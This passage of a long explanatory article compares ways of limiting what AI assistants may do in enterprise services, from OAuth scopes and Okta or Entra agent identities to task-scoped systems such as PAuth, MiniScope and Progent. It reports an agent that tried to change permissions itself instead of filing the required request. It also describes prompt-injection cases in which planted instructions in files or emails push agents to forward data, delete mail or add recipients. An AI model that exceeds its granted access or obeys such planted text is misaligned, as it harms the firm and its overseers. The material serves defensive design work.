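3. When Claude needs Asana, it sends that statement back to Okta. As Okta's *Cross App Access* describes it, Okta checks whether the firm has approved Claude and whether Priya's role allows AI access to this data.
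4. If both answers are yes, Okta issues a signed authorisation for Claude to present to Asana.
5. Asana's own server checks the authorisation and issues the access token.

Priya never sees a consent page. If she leaves the firm, disabling her Okta account also stops Claude from getting new tokens in her name. Tokens already issued can remain valid after the account is disabled, as they can with Entra, but Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* points out that administrators can make tokens expire sooner, since renewing them no longer interrupts anyone. That would also give a thief less time to use a stolen token.

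Marta gets one list of which assistants can reach which services, and a log of each time Okta allowed a connection. Okta's announcements also promise a central record of the actions an agent takes, but the protocol itself doesn't provide one. Under the draft standard published by the IETF (2026), which maintains OAuth, the service being accessed still issues its own tokens, and the assistant uses them directly with that service. Okta's log would therefore show that Claude connected to Asana for Priya at 10:04, but Marta would have to look in Asana's log to find out what Claude read.

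Okta divides its price list in a similar way. In August, Okta (2026) added Cross App Access to its standard sign-in product at no extra cost. A table in the announcement compares the standard product with a separate subscription, Okta for AI Agents, and lists "N/A" for the standard product under what agents can do.

Vendors have been quick to support this approach, but it is unclear how many organisations use it. The Model Context Protocol, the open standard that many connectors use, has incorporated Cross App Access as an official extension. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, declared the extension stable in June and listed Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among those adopting it. Anthropic made its version generally available on 24 August, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026). The more than 20,000 customers of Okta's standard product could use the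 feature, but Okta doesn't report how many do. Ramp does use it, and an engineer there described 2,000 employees getting their connectors with no extra steps.

Support for the arrangement is patchier than the announcements suggest. Notion, which makes shared-notes software, supports it only with Claude, so people who use other assistants still approve access one by one. The search company Exa supports it only for firms that use Okta. That restriction may ease, because Okta announced in November that its agent products would work with identity providers such as Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026).

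The 14 products Okta listed in August included neither Microsoft 365 nor Google Workspace, which is the larger gap for Priya. Her renewal email needs Outlook and SharePoint, so it still depends on Marta's consent in Entra.

### One approval for many jobs

Critics of deciding centrally object that people in one company do different work. Lawyers, account managers and payroll staff might all use Claude, yet a tenant-wide consent gives their assistants the same list of scopes. Marta can't revoke Mail.Send for payroll's assistants, which don't need to send mail, without also revoking it for Priya's.

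Supporters can reply that a single approval can still allow different levels of access. The intersection rule already gives each person's assistant access to different files. User assignment can keep payroll staff off the connector, and an administrator can consent for one user at a time through Graph. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, Marta can enable the write tools for only some roles. For connectors that run through an identity provider, Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains how to choose which roles get each connector and narrow the permissions for a particular role.

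This answers much of the objection, but only Anthropic's software enforces a limit set in Claude's settings. When Marta turns off the send tool for payroll there, Entra still lists Mail.Send for the whole tenant, so Microsoft would accept a message sent from a payroll clerk's account under that scope. If she revokes the scope in Entra, Microsoft enforces the limit, but it applies to everyone in the tenant.

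Central approval can also spread access to people who would never have asked for it. Before Supabase, a database service, adopted the new arrangement, only an organisation's owners could connect it to Claude. Now one administrator's approval makes it available to every employee who signs in, within the permissions each already has. The old consent prompt may have been a poor safeguard, but a person who never answered it had no connection that could be stolen or misused. The administrator's approval also may not cover every connection, because Anthropic lets employees add personal connectors alongside the managed ones.

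Roles are also a coarse way to divide up work. Even if Marta limited the connector to account managers and removed every scope they don't use, Priya's assistant could still send her client the walk-away price, because account managers need to read mail about prices and write to clients.

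## The view that an agent needs its own account and less access than a person

Companies already give employees different access depending on their jobs. Some security specialists would also separate an employee's access from that of the employee's agent. They would give the agent its own account, choose its permissions separately and trust it less than they trust the person.

In Help Net Security's interview *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data, says he wants companies to treat agents as "lower-trust identities". A firm would then not let Priya's assistant open a file just because she can, since the assistant may do a job in a way nobody expected when the firm granted the permission.

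Speed is one reason for the lower trust. If Priya opened a folder of salaries by mistake, she would probably notice and close it, but an agent could have read every file in it by then. Microsoft similarly says that many administrator powers, such as deleting users, assume "a human administrator with careful intent". An agent that misunderstood its instructions could do a lot of damage before anyone stepped in.

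Agents also act in ways their designers didn't intend. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing the required request. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. One anecdote can't show how often agents behave this way, but the attempt would have failed harmlessly if the agent had lacked the power to change permissions.

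Some agents work when nobody is present, so they have no user whose access they could borrow. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets for every customer and belongs to no single employee. Thakker would let it read the queue and change only labels and routing, which is probably less than any of the support staff can do.

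Thakker would also give an agent that helps one person its own identity, and attach that person's identity to each request. An agent working for an engineer could propose a change to the company's servers and preview the effects. Applying the change would need a separate permission and the same review as an engineer's own change.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no product to sell in this area, also favours separate identities. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked companies and researchers how to identify agents and limit what they may do, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One question was how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

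The paper received more than 600 responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on them to criticise the common shortcut of giving an agent a person's passwords. It argues that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. It also warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and, for example, delete an entire dataset.

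NIST followed this in October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. For example, an agent that decides it needs the payroll files should not gain access to them as a result.

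NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre running the project, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September executive order.)

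The respondents disagreed about how much has to change. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo reports that some want to adapt existing standards and a smaller group wants to replace them. NIST itself is building on OAuth and other established standards. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues for starting from first principles, because a credential can establish which agent is calling but can't guarantee what it will do next. An employee's password has the same limitation. The paper's better evidence is that existing standards don't cover long chains of agents.

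Few companies give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. One obstacle is the number of accounts to manage. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, a category that includes ordinary software as well as agents, which found 144 non-human identities for every human one.

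### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's answer is Entra Agent ID, an extension of Entra that lets a company create many agent accounts from one template. Microsoft has a commercial interest in separate accounts, since companies would manage them in its own product. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), based on the security firm's own tests, describes the parts:

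- The blueprint is the template. It holds the credentials and sets which permissions agents may inherit.
- The blueprint principal represents the blueprint in one company's tenant, much as a service principal represents an ordinary application.
- An agent identity is the account that an agent normally uses. One blueprint can have many.
- An agent user is an optional second account that behaves much like an employee's.

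An agent identity has no password or key of its own. The blueprint it was made from signs in with the blueprint's credential and gets an exchange token for that agent. The agent identity then trades that token for an access token to a service such as Graph. This leaves fewer secrets to manage, but someone who stole the blueprint's credential could affect every agent made from it.

An agent inherits a permission from its blueprint only if the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and somebody has consented to it on the blueprint principal. Suppose Marta creates ten agents for ten sales teams. The blueprint allows them to inherit Files.Read and Mail.Read, and she has consented to Files.Read and Calendars.Read on the blueprint principal. All ten inherit only Files.Read, though Marta can grant further permissions to any one of them directly.

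Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes two ways to set the first condition. Marta can list the scopes, up to 40 for each service, or allow agents to inherit every delegated scope for that service. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list. If Marta chooses the second option and later adds Mail.Send to the blueprint because one team needs it, the other nine teams' agents get it too. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity's own entry, so she could miss the change when checking those agents. To learn what an agent can do, she also has to look at the blueprint and its principal.

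The agents depend on Marta in another way. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records an August clarification that agent identities can't open a consent prompt for a user, so an administrator has to approve their delegated permissions in advance. A company that gives agents separate accounts therefore still relies on its administrators to choose the right permissions.

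### What Microsoft bars agents from holding

An administrator can normally consent to almost anything on the company's behalf, but Microsoft limits what administrators can grant to agents. Nobody can make an agent a Global Administrator, for instance, and even a Global Administrator can't grant an agent the Graph permission to change every user's account. Microsoft also bars custom roles for agents. The table gives examples from Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026 and from Compass Security's tests.

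| | Barred for agents | Allowed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Entra roles | Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator, User Administrator | Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator, Teams Administrator |
| Graph permissions | User.ReadWrite.All, Application.ReadWrite.All, Chat.Read.All (application form) | User.Read.All, Application.ReadUpdate.All, Mail.Read (delegated form) |

Microsoft says agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", yet its list on the same page includes the administrator roles for email, files and Teams. If the SharePoint Administrator role works for an agent as it does for a person, the agent could give itself access to all 400 of the firm's sites. Microsoft says the list will change over time.

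Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. These totals are a poor measure of safety, since many of the 944 may be harmless. But Compass Security classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous. Some had effects similar to blocked ones. For example, Microsoft blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which still lets an agent make sensitive changes to other applications.

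These restrictions mainly protect tenant administration. They do little to prevent a leak through the renewal email, because Microsoft treats reading one user's mail with consent as an ordinary permission for an agent. Priya's assistant could have its own agent identity, hold delegated Mail.Read and Mail.Send permissions, and still send her client the walk-away price. It would have less access than Priya only if somebody at the firm chose to give it less.

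### One agent, two users

An agent with its own access can also leak information that an assistant with exactly its user's access would not. Suppose the firm sets up a renewals agent that anyone in sales can message. Its account can read the contracts and pricing folders. Priya may read both, but Owen, a contractor who drafts proposals, may read only the contracts. Owen asks the agent how low the firm would go with Priya's client. The agent looks in the pricing folder and tells him the walk-away price.

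SharePoint checked the agent's rights, which were sufficient, but not Owen's. The agent was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. If Owen had used an assistant with exactly Owen's access, SharePoint would have denied access.

Thakker's remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a similar rule in *Overlaying Governance*, in which the system checks every action against the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it. If *A* is what the agent's account may read and *R* is what the requester may read, the agent may read only *A* ∩ *R* when answering that person. The table adds a folder of staff leave records, which Priya can open but the agent's account can't.

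| Folder | Agent's account | Priya | Owen | Agent answering Priya | Agent answering Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Staff leave | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The pricing row solves the problem in Owen's case. The staff leave row shows the benefit of a separate account. An assistant with all of Priya's access could mention a colleague's medical leave to a client, but an agent whose own account can't open the leave record could not.

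Entra can run a version of this check. With delegated permissions, a user signs in through an application, which then uses the agent identity on the user's behalf. But the agent's side of the check is then a list of scopes, so an agent with the delegated form of Files.Read.All can still open the staff leave folder for Priya. Keeping the agent out would require a narrower permission, such as one that covers only selected sites.

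The combined check also depends on knowing who is asking, and an overnight job may have no requester. It doesn't cover everyone who reads the answer, either. If Priya asks about pricing in a group chat that includes Owen, the agent may open the folder for her and post the price where Owen can see it. An agent that remembers earlier conversations could also repeat to Owen what it found for Priya, without opening the folder again. In February, Booth and colleagues raised the related problem of how to tell whether users may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. They were calling for comments and didn't propose a method.

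### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent may hand part of a job to another agent. Priya's assistant could search her mail while a document agent looks for the draft contract. The document agent needs to read files, but it doesn't need to read her messages or send anything.

Otsuka and colleagues hold that each such step must narrow the set of permitted actions. If *P* is what Priya may do, *Q* what her assistant may do for her and *D* what the document agent may do for the assistant, then *D* ⊆ *Q* ⊆ *P*. Otherwise, Priya could get around her own limits by asking an agent that asks a more powerful one, which would then use authority she never had.

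Narrowing an agent's permissions also limits the harm from prompt injection. If the draft contract contains a planted instruction to email the firm's files to a stranger, the document agent can't obey it, because it can't send mail. The protection is only partial, because the document agent might copy the instruction into its reply, and the assistant that reads the reply has permission to send mail.

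OAuth enforces the first step reasonably well, because the service refuses requests outside the token's scopes. But according to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth cannot link several such steps, and no standard in use lets a service verify a whole chain. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent passes a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. OAuth could handle this only with several nested tokens, each with its contents fixed when issued.

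The simplest option is for the assistant to pass on its own token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so the document agent would receive every permission the assistant has. Thakker warns that forwarding tokens also gives attackers another place to steal them at each step. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to its intended holder. This makes a stolen copy much less useful, but it doesn't reduce the token's permissions.

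A better method is OAuth Token Exchange, an existing extension that lets an agent trade one token for another and records both the agent and the user. The assistant can use it to request a token with fewer permissions for the document agent. The server that issues the new token sets its permissions, so whether they are narrower depends on how that server is configured. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the details of the original authorisation along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step. NIST describes this as work in progress.

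Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, propose moving the access decision out of the token. Their system stores each delegation as a record with conditions, such as permission to edit proposals but not budgets, or to read a mailbox only from inside the company network. It checks the records each time an agent acts, and the action must also pass the company's existing access rules. The company could therefore keep its current permissions without writing a second set for agents. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic sets of permissions. Those tests can't show how well the system would work with a real company's forgotten groups and overshared folders.

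Someone still has to decide what each agent needs. Scott would give a sub-agent only the access its task requires, and would ask agent security vendors what happens when an authorised agent requests data its task doesn't need. Scott also admits that a security chief often doesn't know whether a given dataset suits a given job. The people responsible for the data are more likely to know, but they usually aren't there when an agent requests it.

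## The view that authority should cover one task only

On this view, an agent should get only the authority its stated task requires and lose it when the task ends, which supporters call task-scoped authorisation. The person who assigns the task is usually present when the agent asks for access and has just said what the task involves, so their request should set the limit. For example, Priya's assistant could get permission to write to one client this morning, rather than permission to write to anyone until December.

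### Operators and operations

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Beyond OAuth* (2026). They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope covers only the operator. If a user tells an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can only ask the user to let the agent make transfers, and the user must agree or give up on the task. The bank isn't told that the user wanted only one payment of $100 to Bob.

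Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", can't limit an agent to one task. A payment has a recipient, an amount and a date, and a bank can't offer a scope for every combination. It would have to divide amounts into bands, and an agent told to pay $100 could pay $499 under a $500 band. Some values also don't exist yet when the user consents. Someone who says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account" hasn't named an amount, and Chase can't calculate it because the balance is at another bank.

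The last point is the most persuasive. A service can avoid the first two problems by letting each request carry its own values, as an existing OAuth extension does, but only if somebody knows the values in advance.

### How PAuth works

The system that Sharma and colleagues built, PAuth, has each service work out for itself which calls the user's task implies. Their example of the two banks runs like this, with a Citi credit card balance of $400:

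1. The user approves the wording of the task and signs it electronically, so the agent can't alter it. Both banks receive the signed text.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program. The model sees no outside material while translating, so a planted instruction can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the one call that the bank should expect, which the researchers call a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer from the user's Chase account to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
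4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns the figure in a signed envelope, which records both the value, $400, and where it came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the amount requested.
6. The two match, so Chase makes the payment without asking the user anything.

If the agent asks for $101, or tries to send the $100 to somebody else, Chase asks the user about that payment. The agent can't get a larger payment through by reporting a balance of $4,000, because it can't forge Citi's signature. If the user had added the condition "only if the balance is over $1,000", Chase's slice would also include that test, and the $100 payment would fail it.

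Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to an escrow company handling the purchase of a house. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector and the seller as the contract specifies, without asking the buyer to approve each payment. After closing, the company can't take any more of the buyer's money.

### The AuthBench test

To test PAuth, the researchers built AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel, office work and shopping. Most come from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for agents that may encounter planted instructions. The researchers ran each task normally, then tried calls that the task didn't imply. These calls changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user anything. It blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which means it would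 ask the user about them, since it never refuses a call outright.

Once a service has the right slice, it compares values exactly, so a changed value is bound to fail. This makes the result for the 634 calls less impressive than it sounds. The translation is the difficult step. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct, which is good evidence that the translation works on tasks like these. They acknowledge that the tasks were favourable, because most were unambiguous and every tool they needed was available.

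They had also rewritten some of the tasks. With AgentDojo's original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks proceeded without a question to the user. One of the others asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with details in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten version gives the colleague's name, her email address and the two channels. This is a much better instruction for a machine, but the original is closer to how people ask for things at work.

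### What PAuth takes for granted

PAuth's guarantee holds if several other things do:

- The task is unambiguous, and the user has read it carefully before signing.
- The screen shows the user the text that the services will receive, and the connections are secure.
- Each service tells the truth about its own data. Citi could still lie about the Citi balance.
- Each service's model translates the task correctly.

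Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous requests as a separate problem, pointing out that OAuth gives the agent far too much power even when the request is as clear as "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob." That is true, but when a request is unclear, the slice of authority granted for the task could still allow something the user didn't mean.

The researchers also argue that a bad translation would usually do no harm, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match the exact account and amount that an attacker wants. This argument is convincing for attacks but less so for honest misunderstandings, because an agent and a service running similar models could misread the same sentence in the same way, and the service would then approve the mistake.

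This approach also reduces privacy, because a service has to see the task to check a call against it. In the version the researchers tested, every connected service received the signed text, even if the task didn't use that service. Translation is cheap, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task, but each service has to do it.

Services would also need new software. For those that don't adopt it, a company could run an intermediary that checks each call and passes it on using ordinary OAuth. Priya's firm could use one with Outlook and SharePoint, but the intermediary would hold the broad tokens, and the firm's security would depend on it.

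### Requests that carry values

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines an OAuth extension that lets a request carry values. An application puts them in a field called authorization_details, which it can send alongside scopes or instead of them. In the paper's example, an application requests permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number. The user consents to that payment, and the bank's servers enforce the details. An application can similarly request permission to read one folder and write to a single file inside it.

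Under this extension, one request can list several items for the user to approve together, so Sharma and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say an agent's user would have to confirm every call. But every value must be known when the user approves the request, so the extension can express "€123.50 to Merchant A" but not "a quarter of whatever Citi reports".

It also leaves a lot for each service to define. A service must reject any type of request it doesn't recognise, so an assistant couldn't ask to "send mail to this address only" unless the mail service had created such a type. According to Zehavi (2026), the extension has no way of describing these types to applications. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would add one, along with error messages explaining how to fix a request with too little detail. Servers also have no standard way to tell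 whether one request asks for less than another. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. This makes it harder to give an agent a narrower version of an earlier approval.

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a draft from engineers at Huawei, would let an application receive a delegation token and use its own key to make more limited, subordinate tokens from it. Each subordinate token can carry fewer scopes or narrower authorization_details, can be limited to a single use, and can't outlast its parent. Because each one contains its parent, the service can check the whole chain, which ordinary OAuth tokens don't allow.

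Priya's assistant could then give the document agent a token that lets it read one contract for five minutes. With Token Exchange, the assistant would have to ask the authorisation server for each such token. Under the draft it makes them itself, which is quicker but leaves the authorisation server with no record of them. The method limits helpers but not the assistant, whose key can produce any token within the original grant. An attacker who took over the assistant would have the whole grant. The proposal is also at an early stage, and its March version was due to expire on 3 September 2026.

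### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Other researchers keep the scopes that services already offer and try to grant as few as possible. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan listing the calls it means to make. The system works out the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls and asks the user to allow it once, for the session, or always. It then checks each call against what the user allowed. The system keeps the real credentials itself, so the agent can't get a token with a harmless plan and use it for something else.

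Finding the smallest set isn't as simple as taking the narrowest scope for each call, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 possible calls. MiniScope therefore gives each scope *v* a cost, the number of different calls it allows, and minimises the total:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the chosen scopes must together allow every call in the plan. For example, a plan might have two calls. One scope allows the first call and nine others, a second allows the second call and seven others, and a third allows both calls and ten others. Picking the narrowest scope for each call gives a total of 10 + 8 = 18. The third scope alone gives 12, so the solver picks it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there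 is always a single best answer.

MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took. When the researchers asked language models to choose the scopes, commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The researchers also applied the solver to real connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested broader scopes than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 kinds of call when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. Its advertised functions only read mail, but the permissions also let it change and delete messages.

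MiniScope can't restrict an agent more finely than the available scopes allow. It doesn't prevent an agent from making an approved type of call with the wrong recipient, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. For the renewal email, it would probably choose Mail.Read, Sites.Read.All and Mail.Send, much as Anthropic's connector does. Priya's assistant would lose these permissions at the end of the session, but until then it could email anyone.

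### Rules on the contents of a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places the limits on the values of a tool's arguments. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet a stated condition, such as the recipient being on a list. Each rule also has a priority and a response for blocked calls, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the agent to try another way. If two rules of equal priority conflict, the one that forbids the call takes precedence. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

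People can write general rules by hand, such as one that never lets an agent delete a database. Progent has a language model write task-specific rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to pay Apple but doesn't give an account number. The first rules allow a transfer to anyone. Once a trusted tool returns Apple's account number, the revised rules allow transfers only to that account.

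The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 41.2% |
| A model writes the rules once, at the start | 3.8% |
| The rules also change during the task | 2.2% |
| As above, with attacks aimed at the model that writes the rules | 4.0% |

These are large reductions, and the agents did their work about as well as before. But the model that writes the rules can make mistakes, so there is no guarantee. On another benchmark, model-written rules cut the rate of successful attacks from 70.3% to 7.3%, while hand-written rules cut it to zero. Sharma and colleagues describe Progent as enforcing policies that somebody wrote in advance, regardless of the task. That description fits the hand-written rules but not the model-written ones. The model-written rules are an attempt to solve the same problem as PAuth, with weaker guarantees but no changes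 to the services.

Checks on the values in a tool call are not yet the norm. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three widely used kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call based on its actual values.

A company could also combine a limit for the task with one for the job. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a ceiling on permissions for each role, a classifier that selects permissions within that ceiling for each task, and a list of combinations that no agent may hold. An administrator would set the ceiling, so the company could keep central control and still limit each task. Forbidding an assistant to read private mail and write to outsiders at the same time would stop a lot of thefts, but it would also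 block the renewal email, which needs both permissions.

### When the plan changes

A task-scoped limit is hard to set at the start because the agent may not yet know what the task will require. Priya's assistant might find that the draft contract has moved to another site, or that her contact at the client has left. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Zhou and Zhang (2026), lists such incomplete plans among the main difficulties. If the first grant is too narrow, the assistant gets stuck, but if it covers every possibility, it is no longer limited to the task. Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving the agent a little access to explore, then having it request the rest once it has a plan.

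When an agent makes a new plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest addition to the permissions the user has already granted. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about a film night. The message contains a planted instruction to delete the email after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. Deleting the email requires full access to Gmail, so the user gets a prompt and can refuse. However, MiniScope keeps existing permissions fixed when it recalculates, so an agent's authority can grow during a long session but doesn't shrink.

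Progent's rules can become narrower or wider, and widening them is dangerous if the information prompting the change came from an attacker. The model therefore first decides whether a call might justify a change without seeing what the call returned, and it sees the result only if it decides that the call might. In the tests, the model could widen the rules without asking anyone. Zhou and Zhang, however, describe Progent as requiring approval for any widening, which is safer but interrupts the user more often.

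With PAuth, a change that the signed text doesn't cover leads to a question or a new task. Sharma and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards agents for planning the whole job before they start.

An assistant should not give all new information equal weight. Suppose Priya has authorised an email to the client's contract manager. If the firm's directory lists the manager as Lena, the assistant can use that name to carry out Priya's request. If a message in the thread says to copy in somebody called Bob, that is a request for a new recipient, which the message cannot authorise. Zhou and Zhang propose that systems record which decisions each source may influence.

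They also point out that how much authority a task seems to need depends on the plan chosen. An assistant could write Priya's summary from her correspondence with Lena, or it could search her whole mailbox first. A solver given the second plan would find the smallest set of permissions that allows the search, even though the search is needlessly intrusive. They want the agent to look for an adequate plan that stays within the authority the user has already granted before it asks for more.

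An agent can exceed its authority even when its plan stays the same. If the mail service times out, the assistant may send the email again without knowing that the first copy arrived. Two helpers that each have permission to buy one item can buy two when the user wanted one. Preventing this takes a shared record of what the task has already used up. An authorised call can also give the agent new powers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that has permission to rent one read-only computer and receives an administrator's credentials with it. Nobody had authorised the agent to use those credentials. Zhu and Wang would withhold anything an agent acquires until a second check has established what the acquired resource can do.

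### Priya's email as a single task

Suppose Priya writes, "Email Lena a summary of where the renewal stands." Task-scoped authority can limit the agent to sending one email, with Lena as the only recipient. This would block a planted instruction to forward the contract to a stranger, or an attempt to write to Lena's competitors.

However, the limit has to reach the service that carries out the action. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves sending one particular summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that specifies only permission to send mail, so the mail service accepts it for any message to anyone. With the current Mail.Send permission, another system would have to check the recipient before the request reached Microsoft's servers.

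The email's content is harder to check. "A summary of where the renewal stands" doesn't determine the email's words, so PAuth has nothing to compare them with. PAuth represents model-written text with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the mail service asks Priya for approval when the assistant tries to send its summary. Alternatively, the assistant can write the summary first and include the full text in the task she signs. Either way, Priya has to read the email and decide whether it is fit to send, and people may not do that well when software asks them often.

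A Progent rule could block any email containing the exact walk-away price, but it would miss a hint such as "we have some room to move". Someone would also need to know, before the assistant started, that the price was secret.

| Approach | What it could fix for Priya | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The scopes, for one session | Which messages the assistant reads, who it writes to and what it writes |
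| Rich Authorization Requests | The recipient and the contract file, if Microsoft defined types for them | The wording of the email |
| Subordinate tokens | What a helper agent may read, and for how long | Everything the assistant itself may do |
| Progent | The recipient, and phrases the email must not contain | The same facts in other words |
| PAuth | The recipient, and the exact text once Priya has approved it | Whether Priya should have approved it |

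Narrowing what the assistant may read helps protect only one of her two secrets. If it could open only messages about the renewal, it would probably never see the note about her colleague's medical leave. But even a perfect limit would let it read the email with the walk-away price, because that email is about the renewal.

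## The view that appropriateness depends on context that permissions cannot express

Once Priya's assistant has read the email with the walk-away price, emailing the price to Priya's manager would be helpful, but emailing it to the client could cost the firm a lot of money. According to the view from privacy research, permissions can't allow one of these emails and block the other.

The view rests on contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. Under this theory, people respect privacy when they gather information in ways that suit the context and share it only as the norms of that context allow.

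### The five parameters

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. This is different from secrecy. Clients expect lawyers to share their qualifications, and the tax office requires people to reveal their earnings, but neither flow violates anyone's privacy. A priest who repeats a confession does violate it. To judge a flow, Nissenbaum needs to know five things:

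- the subject, who is the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes from one to the other, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent or because the law requires it.

The theory identifies people by their roles, such as doctor, friend or manager, and covers only personal information. The note about a colleague's medical leave fits that scope, but the walk-away price is about a company, so applying the theory to it means extending the theory. The extended theory can still sort appropriate flows from inappropriate ones, because people at a company have firm expectations about who should hear a price. Nissenbaum's moral arguments for privacy are harder to apply, because the harm from leaking a price is mostly commercial.

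| | Price sent to Priya's manager | Price sent to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The firm | The firm |
| Sender | Priya, through her assistant | Priya, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The manager responsible for the deal | The other side in the negotiation |
| Type of information | The lowest price the firm would accept | The lowest price the firm would accept |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to help the firm negotiate | No confidence, and the client may use it against the firm |
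| Scopes used | Mail.Read, Mail.Send | Mail.Read, Mail.Send |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No |

Task-scoped authority can provide a rule about recipients, but such a rule is not enough. Suppose that a week later the manager decides to make the client a final offer at the walk-away price and asks Priya to send it. The recipient, information and scopes are the same as in the right-hand column, but the email is now appropriate because the manager has authorised it. A rule that the price must never go to the client would block it.

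Marking the information as sensitive wouldn't determine whether sharing it is appropriate either, because Priya's colleague may be happy for her to know about the medical leave, and the personnel department has to know. Nissenbaum rejects accounts of privacy that depend on a single factor, such as sensitivity or the subject's control. When Cambridge Analytica received data gathered through Facebook, people objected to which company had received it as well as to the lack of consent.

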